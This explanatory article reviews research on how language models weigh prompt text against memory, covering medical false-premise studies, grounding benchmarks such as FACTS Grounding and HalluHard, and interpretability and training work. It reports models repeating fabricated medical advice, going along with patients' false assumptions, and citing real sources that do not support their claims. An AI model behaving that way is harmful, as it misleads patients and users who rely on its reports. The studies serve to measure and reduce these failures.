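Shorter cases led to more hallucinations than longer ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Chatbots Often Spread Medical Falsehoods, Study Finds* (2025). A longer case gives the model more real symptoms to discuss, so it can more easily leave out the false one, which counted as a success. The models may therefore have been no better at spotting the false symptom in longer cases.

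### Why a grounding instruction could backfire

Suppose the hospital had told the model to treat the case notes as its only source of truth. If the model followed this instruction, it might not invent an explanation of what the Pellworth test measures, since the notes don't give one. But it would also have to accept the positive result, and it couldn't use the best evidence that the test isn't real, which is that nothing in its memory matches the name.

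The absence of a test from a model's memory is weaker evidence of a false detail than a contradiction. When a prompt gives the wrong director for a famous film, the model's memory contains another name. An invented test is missing from its memory, but so is a real test that came into use after the knowledge cutoff or one that a hospital calls by its own name.

The Mount Sinai group's next study included errors that a model should be able to contradict. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that the study, published in February 2026, covered nine models and more than a million prompts. Some of the prompts were real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, such as advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Several models repeated this advice as ordinary medical guidance. Klang attributes this to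 the models being influenced more by how a claim is written than by whether it is correct.

### Newer models and other false premises

Cautions of this kind still help on more recent tests, though many errors remain. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on another experiment led by Mount Sinai, in which 20 open-weight models received an unsafe instruction and chose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Brief reminders to verify the request or refer it to someone else lowered the rate of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. This 39% relative reduction is similar to the one for invented terms, although disobeying an unsafe instruction is a different skill from recognizing that a disease doesn't exist.

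Without a caution, models now differ widely. Arena, which compares AI models, describes a test of 100 questions that arrange real technical terms into nonsense, some of it medical. Three LLM judges decided whether each model clearly rejected the question. GPT-4o rejected 12% of the questions, GPT-5.4 48% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 91%. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the judges, but even if it had approved all its own replies, the other two would have had to approve about 86% of them on average. Extended reasoning didn't reliably help, and it made several families of models worse. Arena suggests that training a model to reason teaches it to solve whatever problem it receives, so it uses the extra reasoning to construct an answer.

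Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used a design closer to the Mount Sinai one. They asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as a fictitious type of brace. On those 45, Claude Opus 4.5 expressed some doubt in 42.2% of its replies and Llama 3.3 in 8.9%. A program detected doubt by searching for 36 hedging phrases, so it may have missed doubt that was phrased differently.

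Allaf and Ozcan also judged which errors could change a patient's treatment. They found such errors in 26.7% of replies to questions with an invention and 1.8% of replies to the other questions. Part of that gap comes from their scoring rules, which let them record a made-up treatment procedure only if the question contained an invention. Comparing only the 45 questions with an invention avoids this problem. Such errors were almost as common when the invention was a detail in a realistic clinical question (24.8%) as when the whole question was about it (29.0%).

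A model can notice a false detail and still act on it. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects questions from a Reddit forum, choosing ones where doctors corrected the patient's assumption instead of answering as asked. In an example based on this material, a 67-year-old woman with diabetes and a red toe asks how to remove a splinter, when she needs urgent care in person. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then gave her steps for approaching it safely.

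On 100 of these questions, GPT-5 corrected a false assumption 88% of the time but went along with one 73% of the time, so it must have done both on at least 61 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had rates of 78% and 60%. The Mount Sinai definition is hard to apply to replies that do both, since it counts flagging an error as a success and elaborating on it as a failure.

Sambara and colleagues then told the models to identify any false assumptions before answering. Qwen3 32B went along with 56% of them, down from 80%, but Claude's rate fell only from 60% to 55% and GPT-5's from 73% to 72%. Even when the researchers supplied a list of the false assumptions, Claude went along with 33% of them and GPT-5 with 60%. The researchers suspect that training for helpfulness is partly responsible, because it rewards models for answering the question asked.

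### Deferring to the prompt or resisting it

A model should usually defer to the prompt on local facts because the operator has information that the model can't get elsewhere. A hospital, for example, knows what it calls its own tests. If a model treated every unfamiliar detail as a possible error, it would do the same to the facts that the prompt is there to supply.

However, supplied text can be wrong about things the model does know, and the consequences can be serious. The advice to drink cold milk and the false driving time that the hospital robot repeated are both examples.

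Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, tried to measure both sides at once. They call a model situationally faithful if it answers correctly whether the supplied text is true or false, and they score this as

SF = (A_true + A_false) ÷ 2,

where A_true is the model's accuracy with true text and A_false its accuracy with false text. They gave GPT-4o mini each question twice, once with each kind of text. One prompt told it to use the text, and another warned that the text might be wrong and that it should rely on its own judgment.

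The table gives percentages for four of their six question sets. RedditQA uses real posts that contain mistakes, and FreshQA includes facts that change over time.

| Questions | Correct from memory | True text: plain | True text: warned | False text: plain | False text: warned | Warning helps if false texts exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 80.7 | 96.0 | 91.5 | 12.5 | 79.0 | 6 |
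| TriviaQA | 81.7 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 12.3 | 48.0 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | 62.0 | 88.7 | 82.0 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 14 |
| FreshQA | 53.0 | 96.3 | 93.7 | 2.3 | 26.3 | 10 |

The last column is a calculation from the other figures. If a share f of the texts is false, overall accuracy is

(1 − f) × A_true + f × A_false.

On RedditQA, the warning lowers accuracy by 4.5 points when the text is true and raises it by 66.5 points when the text is false. It therefore improves overall accuracy if more than about 6% of the texts are false (4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 66.5)). The SF score is calculated as if half the texts were false, which makes caution look more useful than it would be to a business that checks its own prompt.

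Besides adding the warning, Huang and colleagues moved the text after the question, an order they had found in a pilot makes a model rely more on its memory. The model is also from 2024, and Jeripity Venkata found that newer ones respond very differently to being told to use their own knowledge.

A warning can lead to a correct answer only if the model learned that answer in pre-training. If the Linden's owner mistypes the new closing time, the model has learned only the old one, so answering from pre-training instead of the prompt replaces one wrong answer with another. A general warning therefore does some harm and almost no good for questions about a café's hours, but it could help a lot with advice about internal bleeding, which medical textbooks cover at length.

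### Separating the owner's text from the customer's

A developer can ground a chatbot in one part of its prompt and caution it that another part may be wrong. Suppose a customer writes, "You're open until midnight on Fridays, so can I book for eleven?" The Linden's system prompt could include these instructions: "The hours below come from the owner. Use them even if they differ from what you remember. Customers may be mistaken about the hours, so correct them politely."

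Labelling doubtful text may not be enough to stop it from influencing a model's answer. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of replies that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. An advertisement isn't necessarily false, though, and labelling it is different from explicitly instructing the model to disregard it, which might work better.

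Sorting text by author can also fail because authors are reliable about some subjects and not others. The recommendation of cold milk was in a hospital's discharge note, which a developer would naturally mark as trusted. A patient's message would count as unverified, even though the patient knows best where it hurts. Sambara and colleagues warn that doubting what patients report can undermine their trust, but their test doesn't measure how often models correct people who are right.

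Sorting claims by who is in a position to know them might work better. A hospital's chatbot could accept the hospital's word on visiting hours and the patient's word on symptoms, but check general medical claims from either. If it didn't recognise a disease, test or drug, it could ask for the name again before giving any advice that depended on it. There seems to be no published test of a prompt with these instructions, and the model would still have to work out which kind of claim it was reading.

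## Long documents and long conversations

In most of the experiments so far, a model read one short text and gave one short answer. A bank's chatbot may have to summarise a twenty-page contract and then answer three more questions about it. Two benchmarks cover these harder cases. In FACTS Grounding, models write long answers from a supplied document, and an answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim. The best model in December 2025 scored 74.2%. In HalluHard, models answer several questions in a row and cite their sources. The best model had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Neither benchmark combines a supplied document with a conversation, which many businesses need.

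### Answering from a document

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) introduced 1,719 examples, each with a document, a user's request and a system instruction to rely on that document alone. In one example, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and what they mean for human window cleaners. The instruction begins "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context" and then bans external knowledge.

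People wrote the requests, mostly about medicine, law, technology and finance, and avoided any that needed mathematics, complex reasoning or creativity. The benchmark therefore tests finding and restating facts, which is generally easier for models than reasoning about them.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on documents of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 20,000 words. But the average document has only 2,500 tokens, or about 1,600 words, so a model's overall score mostly reflects documents the length of a magazine article. A hospital can't infer much from that score about how the model would handle a 60-page handbook.

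### Why a vague answer fails

A model can avoid unsupported claims by making hardly any claims. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully grounded but useless. The Linden's chatbot could do the same by telling every customer that the closing time depends on the day.

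LLM judges therefore check each answer in two stages:

1. They decide whether it addresses the request. In the original version, an answer was out only if all three judges rejected it.
2. Each judge decides whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer.

The final score is the share of answers that pass both stages, averaged over the judges. In 2024, the first stage lowered the models' scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points, which moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

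The filter removes only the worst answers, as Jacovi and colleagues intended. In their check against human ratings, GPT-4o seems to have caught only about 19% of the inadequate answers, and a rule that rejects an answer only when all three judges agree can't catch more than the most lenient judge catches alone. An answer that gives the Linden's weekday hours but omits Sunday's would probably pass. It would fail Lee and colleagues' stricter definition of grounding, which requires all the essential facts.

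Longer answers are more likely to fail the second stage. If a model writes 15 claims per answer and each has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the rest, the chance that all 15 pass is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. A model can therefore score in the seventies with a low error rate per claim, though a reader of a medical summary may care more about whether the summary contains any error.

### New judges, lower scores

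Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental was the first leader, with 83.6% in December 2024. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark results, later listed a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led a new version of the benchmark with only 74.2%.

The models hadn't become worse. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the same documents and requests but replaced the judges and slightly changed the judges' instructions. They compared old and new judges on 320 answers that people had already rated. Their percentages imply that 252 of those answers were grounded and 68 weren't, and that the judges did as follows:

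| Judge | Used in | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 46 | 69 |

The 2024 judges missed most of the ungrounded answers. The 2025 judges catch more, but they also fail many good answers. On these 320 answers, the 2024 judges would have given an average score of 86% and the 2025 judges 70%, while human raters put the true figure at 79%. The change of judges could therefore explain all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent decline. Its score of 74.2% may well be too low, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

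These are the December 2025 grounding scores for ten of the 15 models, in per cent, with a margin of error of two to three points. The last column comes from a separate part of the suite, where models answer hard trivia questions from memory.

| Model | Grounding | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
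| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |
| o4 mini | 29.3 | 20.5 |

A model that recalls more facts from pre-training doesn't necessarily stay closer to a document. Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was slightly less grounded. o3 answered more than three times as many of the trivia questions correctly as GPT-5 mini but scored 22 points lower on grounding. GPT-5.1 also scored about 20 points lower on grounding than its predecessor, GPT-5. All of these models now have successors, but chatbot owners who switch to a newer model should still test grounding again instead of assuming that it has improved.

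### Google's two roles

Google built the benchmark and makes five of the six models that placed in the top three at its two launches. Everyone who wrote the two papers works for Google or for Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns. Kaggle runs the tests and keeps about half the examples private so that developers can't train on them, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025).

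A more specific concern is that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mark the answers and also came second and third. In 2024, Jacovi and colleagues found that judges scored their own answers 3.23% higher on average, and the current panel has no judge from Anthropic or xAI. However, GPT-4o gave Google's two leading models higher marks than it gave itself in 2024, so favouritism by Google's own judge doesn't explain their lead. A judge's own knowledge can also bias its marks.

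### No uninstructed comparison

FACTS Grounding can't show how much a grounding instruction helps, because every example includes one. It also can't isolate the effect of the instruction's wording. The wording varies between documents, and some instructions add requirements about tone or bullet points, but no document is tested with two different wordings. Anyone could measure the instruction's effect on the 860 public examples by rerunning them without it.

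The documents come from the web, so models may have read them in training. The test catches true facts that a model adds from memory, but it rarely shows what happens when memory and the document disagree. The writers also chose requests that the document could answer, so the scores barely measure whether a model declines to answer when the document lacks the answer.

### Three questions in a row

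*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to tests of this kind, arguing that they mix up a tendency to hallucinate with the ability to obey an instruction. The combination matters to a business that relies on the instruction, but the paper's alternative shows what happens over several turns.

HalluHard has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model answers one, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up. Each conversation has two follow-ups, so the model gives three answers in all. Each question comes with an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim but no documents, so the model has to rely on memory or, in some runs, on web search.

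To check an answer, a program picks out claims that have citations, searches for the sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. It samples up to five claims per answer. The hallucination rate is

hallucinated claims ÷ claims checked.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so for them the hallucination rate is the share of whole answers that contain an invented package, function or installation command. On about 120 claims about research papers, the automatic judge agreed with two human readers 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The readers agreed with each other 93.5% of the time on the first question and 92.5% on the second.

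These are the rates for the two models tested with and without search, in per cent:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

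Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but with search Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases. Both models are now several releases old. Stronger models in the same family generally did better, so current rates are probably lower.

More reasoning helped less consistently. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% with the most, but the rate was higher with a medium amount of reasoning than with a little. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned for longer also cited more sources, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

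### Invented sources and misreported ones

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because a real source doesn't support the claim. The second failure is harder for a reader to notice. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model cites a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and writes that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". But according to the paper, the questions must have answers that don't change over time.

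For the research questions, the published rates make it possible to separate the two failures. The figures are percentages of all the claims checked.

| Model | Wrong or invented reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |

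The column for wrong references includes some trivial errors, since the judge could reject a real article because its page range was off by one. Search still removed most wrong references for both models, but it reduced misreported sources much less. Even with search, nearly half of GPT-5.2's claims cited a real source that didn't support them.

Part of the reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model that has seen only a paper's title and a few lines is likely to fill in the details from memory. Claude also cited more encyclopaedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, so Claude may have done better partly because its sources were easier to read.

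A business that puts the full text in the prompt avoids this problem, but it shouldn't treat a citation as proof. The Linden's chatbot could write "We have step-free access (source: opening hours page)", citing a real page that contains nothing about access.

Fan and colleagues asked models a separate set of 350 short questions about obscure artworks and papers, some real and some invented. Models abstained more often on the invented ones and guessed more often on the real ones. The researchers suspect that a few traces in the training data are enough to encourage a guess. An old directory listing for a small café would be such a trace. Models did accept invented diseases in the Mount Sinai study, but there the prompt presented the invention as an established fact about a patient.

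### How an error becomes part of the conversation

Hallucination rates rose in later turns for legal, research and medical questions. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes.

Suppose the system prompt doesn't mention parking. A customer asks about it, and the chatbot invents a car park behind the café. The transcript now mentions the car park, and when the customer asks whether it's free, the model answers that it's free for customers. When the customer then asks whether a car can stay there after closing, the reply combines the real closing time with the invented car park, and the text the model received supports both.

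The customer unintentionally makes this worse, because each question assumes the previous answer is correct. This can also happen in HalluHard, where the model that writes the follow-up questions reads the same transcript. Jeripity Venkata's experiments showed that even one earlier answer can make a model less likely to follow a document that contradicts that answer.

The direct evidence for this explanation is modest. Fan and colleagues counted how many of the wrong references in the first answer appeared again later:

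| Model | Wrong references in first answer | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20.5%) |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 152 | 19 (12.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (3.9%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 (3.7%) |

Most wrong references never came back. Some that did might have come from the model's memory again, without any influence from the transcript. A false claim can also do damage without its reference reappearing, as in the car park example, which this count would miss.

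The follow-up questions may have been harder. In programming, the rate fell over the three turns, which the researchers attribute to conversations starting with a broad task and narrowing to a specific fix. So more turns aren't harmful in themselves, and a customer who asks "And on Sunday?" may be asking an easier question than their first. A better test would be to correct the first answer in half the conversations, then ask the same follow-up in all of them.

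The wording of a grounding instruction matters more in a conversation, because the chatbot's earlier replies become part of the prompt. Once the chatbot has mentioned the car park, "Answer only from the information above" allows it to repeat the claim. "Answer only from the owner's facts in the system prompt, even if an earlier reply differs" rules this out, although a model may still fail to obey it.

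A developer can also have a second model check each reply before it enters the transcript. The results for the FACTS judges roughly indicate how well this would work. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49% of the ungrounded answers and wrongly failed 17% of the grounded ones, while GPT-5 caught 68% and wrongly failed 27%. A similar checker would stop many ungrounded replies but also block a fair number of grounded ones.

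## What happens inside the model

An instruction such as "Answer only from the information above" can change which answer a model gives. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can inspect and alter the calculations that lead to the answer. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found that whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory depends heavily on one quantity computed partway through the model. By setting that quantity directly, they could often switch the answer without an instruction. Other research suggests that training can weaken a model's reliance on the prompt.

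### Layers and activations

A language model processes its input in a series of stages called layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers. For each word or piece of a word, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. After the last layer, the model predicts the next word from the list for the last word or piece in the prompt. The numbers it calculates in these layers are called activations. Unlike the weights, they depend on the prompt.

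Researchers use activation patching to find out which activations affect a model's answer. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copy some activations from the first run into the second. If the second run then produces the first prompt's answer, the copied activations must carry information that affects the answer.

### The same question with opposite instructions

Minder and colleagues wrote their prompts in pairs. In one pair, both prompts give London as France's capital and then ask what the capital is. Only the instruction between the statement and the question differs:

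| Instruction | Desired answer |
|---|---|
| "Only listen to the context" | London |
| "Ignore the context" | Paris |

They scored models by pair-accuracy:

pair-accuracy = pairs with both answers correct ÷ all pairs.

A model that answers "London" to both prompts gets half the answers right, but its pair-accuracy is 0, so the measure is stricter than ordinary accuracy. If a model gets 90 of 100 "listen" prompts right and 80 of the matching "ignore" prompts, its pair-accuracy is between 70% and 80%, depending on how many errors fall in the same pairs.

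In the main experiments, a language model wrote the paragraph containing the false statement, for example that Tehran is the capital of Madagascar. After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, three models reached a pair-accuracy of 85% to 95%. Llama reached about 88% without fine-tuning when the prompt included ten worked examples. With only the written instruction, it scored significantly below the 73% it reached when the researchers adjusted its activations. So Llama could learn to follow both instructions, but it didn't do so reliably to begin with.

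### Two answers and a choice

Minder and colleagues reasoned that a model must do at least three things to succeed, in some order:

1. retrieve the remembered answer (Paris),
2. retrieve the supplied answer (London), and
3. choose between them.

To locate each step in the fine-tuned Llama, they patched activations between prompts that differed in only one way.

| What differs | What stays the same | Step it helps to locate |
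|---|---|---|
| The question asks about France or Italy | "Ignore the context" | Retrieving the remembered answer |
| The text gives London or Rome | "Only listen to the context" | Retrieving the supplied answer |
| The instruction is "ignore" or "listen" | The text and the question | Choosing |

The researchers copied only the output of attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier words. When the instruction differed, copying this output for layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. But "London" stayed unlikely until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to register which source to use, and later ones retrieve the answer. Layer 24 was important for retrieving both answers, so the researchers suspect that it loads whichever one the earlier layers selected.

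### Setting one number

If the choice is a simple either-or, the model might not need thousands of numbers to represent it. Minder and colleagues looked for a single direction in the list of activations after layer 16, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list. They wanted a direction for which swapping only the amount of that pattern between the "listen" and "ignore" prompts would also swap the answers.

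Call the list of activations h and the direction u, where u has length 1. The amount of u in h is the dot product u · h. To set that amount to a chosen value c, the researchers replaced h with

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu.

The first two terms remove the existing amount, and the last adds the new one. Suppose the list had only two numbers, h = (2, 5), and the direction was u = (1, 0). Setting c to 6 would give h′ = (6, 5), changing only the first number. For Llama, c = 6 selected the prompt and c = −6 selected memory.

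The researchers then deleted the written instruction and set c instead. The fine-tuned Llama's pair-accuracy was 83%, compared with 95% with the instruction. The same direction also worked in the version they hadn't fine-tuned for the task, which reached 73% this way. This suggests that the untuned model already had a usable switch and that the written instruction often failed to set it.

The base version of Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, scored 0% when the researchers set c without giving it any examples, but it did well with ten examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning the base version made the direction much less effective. The researchers also found suitable directions in Google's Gemma 2 9B and in Mistral 7B, but each model needed its own direction and settings.

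Across the versions of Llama, pair-accuracy correlated strongly (0.908) with how far apart the two instructions pushed the amount of u. A weak instruction may therefore fail because it doesn't change that amount enough. The correlation doesn't prove this, since a more capable model might do better on both measures for some other reason.

The test also offers only two sources, and the prompt always contains an answer. If a customer asks the Linden's chatbot about parking and the prompt doesn't mention it, the chatbot should abstain. Minder and colleagues didn't test whether setting c = 6 would lead the model to abstain or to make up an answer from other text in the prompt.

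Models also did better when they could copy the answer from the prompt than when they had to work it out. In one arithmetic problem, the prompt includes the premise that 5 = 9, and the model must calculate (5 + 1) ÷ 2. The remembered answer is 3, but the answer based on the prompt is (9 + 1) ÷ 2, or 5. *Task Matters* reports a similar difference between copying an answer and choosing one.

### Attention heads with changing roles

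An earlier account attributed the choice between remembered and supplied answers to attention heads, the parts of each layer that separately bring in information from earlier words. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes "memory heads", which promote the remembered answer, and "context heads", which promote the supplied one, mostly in the middle and later layers. If heads had such fixed roles, switching off the memory heads would be a simple way to ground a model in the prompt.

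Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the jobs aren't fixed. They switched off individual heads in a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and measured the change in the probability of the supplied answer. These are the four heads that raised it most when the prompt contained a single false sentence about a capital city:

| Head switched off | Single false sentence | Longer false passage |
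|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The last two heads pushed the output towards the remembered answer when the prompt contained one sentence, and towards the prompt's answer when it contained a passage. Combining changes also had unpredictable effects. With longer passages, altering the three most useful components raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but altering the top ten raised it to only 0.14.

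Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, cite this result as a reason to doubt that changing a single head can reliably steer a model. In their own experiments on 31 models, replacing the question "What is the capital of Poland?" with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is" could change how often a model used its memory rather than the context by as much as 95 percentage points. They also found that the two answers separate clearly only in the second half of the layers, which fits the late retrieval that Minder and colleagues saw in Llama.

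Even if heads change roles, there could still be a single direction, because all the heads add their results to the same list of activations. Different heads could push the same quantity up or down depending on the prompt. Some heads clearly matter. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, suppressed five context heads in each of three small base models, and the context-follow rate fell by 31 to 83 points. Suppressing five random heads from the same half of the model barely changed the rate on average. But they ran this test only with single false sentences, so it doesn't answer Li and colleagues' objection.

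### Steering with a simpler method

In October 2026, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, reported a steering direction that doesn't require paired instructions. They ran each question once alone and once after a passage with a false answer. They averaged the activations at the end of each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average without passage − average with passage.

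They did this at the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions. To steer the model, they added a multiple of v to its activations:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α should steer the model towards its memory and a negative α towards the prompt. Changing α gradually can produce mixed answers. When asked how many episodes the fourth season of *The Flash* has, Llama 3.1 8B first answered with the real number, 23, although the passage gave 360. With some steering towards the passage, it mentioned both numbers but still answered 23. With more steering, it answered 360.

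The table shows how often four models gave the answer from each source on altered passages from Natural Questions, in per cent.

| Model | Memory: unsteered | Memory: steered | Prompt: unsteered | Prompt: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 60.2 |

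The method beat Minder and colleagues' 2024 method in every comparison, which supports the idea of a single direction but casts some doubt on whether the 2024 method finds the best one. Steering towards the prompt, which is what most businesses would want, gained only 6 points for Llama. The paper marks that result as the best in its column, although two rival methods in the same table did slightly better. Steering had no effect on some answers. For example, when a passage placed the George V Coast in Africa, even strong steering towards memory failed to restore the correct answer, Antarctica.

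Steering towards the prompt also caused errors when there was no conflict to resolve. On questions that the models had answered perfectly with no false passage in the prompt, it lowered accuracy to between 85.5% and 91.7%, depending on the question set. A chatbot that always used steering might therefore make new mistakes on ordinary questions.

Lou and colleagues report that the same direction improved performance on harder tasks. On questions with deliberately false retrieved documents, it raised the share of answers that followed the documents from 62% to 82% for Llama and from 71% to 88% for Gemma. The gains were mostly smaller on questions about long conversations. On one of those tests, Llama's success rate rose from 8.5% to 13.2%.

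The paper's explanation of why this works is inconsistent. By its formula, a positive α makes a model rely more on memory, yet its appendix describes mistakes on these harder tasks that a positive α corrected, including failures to follow the documents. Either the signs are mixed up somewhere or the direction does something besides selecting a source. The improvements may be real, but they are weaker evidence for a general switch between prompt and memory than the paper suggests.

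### How training can weaken grounding

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, made models better at using the text they receive only at first. As they tuned Llama 2 7B, its average context-follow rate rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. On passages about fictional world events, the rate rose from 40% to almost 90% before starting to decline. Scores on standard tests kept improving, so a developer who watched only those would have missed the decline.

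The paper attributes the decline to a difference between two kinds of training example. One kind might contain the sentence "Emmy loved playing the violin" and the question "Which instrument did Emmy play?" The model has never heard of Emmy, so it has to read the text. If the same example is about Einstein, the model can answer from memory.

Early in training, the model makes large errors on questions like the one about Emmy, and correcting them makes it rely more on the text. Once it answers those well, more of the remaining improvement comes from questions like the one about Einstein, where relying on memory also reduces the error. Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified model with one layer, under certain assumptions.

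Their experiments on the full model ruled out two simpler explanations. Removing training examples about countries and capitals didn't prevent the decline on questions about capitals, so the model hadn't just memorised more of the relevant facts. Keeping only examples that came with a text didn't prevent it either. But the decline almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the text, which is good evidence for their explanation.

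Zhou and colleagues got a similar effect without training by putting worked examples in the prompt. Only the counterfactual examples made the model rely more on the passage. When Goyal and colleagues added counterfactual examples to the training data, the model did better on altered biographies, which resembled those examples, but not on instructions to finish a famous saying in an unusual way. The added examples also lowered accuracy on an ordinary reading test from 76% to 62%. Telling the model in the prompt to prioritise the text didn't prevent the decline, so prompt wording doesn't reliably reverse the effects of training.

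Pandere and colleagues later compared base and tuned models. When the prompt contained one false sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball," the base models followed it 65% to 87% of the time, and the tuned models 22% to 37%. With a longer false passage, the tuned models still followed it 88% to 99% of the time. The important attention heads were largely the same before and after tuning, so tuning seems to have changed how strongly they act rather than built a new mechanism. The tests used sentence completions with no chat format or instructions, and a base model may repeat a sentence simply because it has just appeared.

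Fouilhé and colleagues found that whether further training increases or reduces a model's reliance on memory depends on the developer. It increased reliance by an average of 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models but reduced it by 12.7 points in Qwen3, so the inversion can happen in training but does not always.

The choice of examples probably explains some of this variation, much as it explained Gemini's doubts about the date. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) also found that instruction tuning can weaken a model's use of supplied text, in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*. Examples that depend on such text were rare in all three training sets they examined. Marking those examples during training, and putting the same marker in the prompt, improved results on tasks that require the text.

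Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, also found that training with supplied text makes models depend on it more. This dependence isn't always an advantage. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that adding more text to the training examples improved Qwen3 models' accuracy when the prompt was right, but generally reduced it when the prompt was wrong or contained no relevant text.

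### How far the results carry over

Most of this research used open models that are tiny by current standards.

| Research | Billions of weights |
|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | 7 to 9 |
| Li and colleagues | 1.6 to 8 |
| Pandere and colleagues | 3 to 4 |
| Goyal and colleagues | About 7 |
| Lou and colleagues | 7 to 9, with a smaller test on four larger models |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | 0.1 to 32 |

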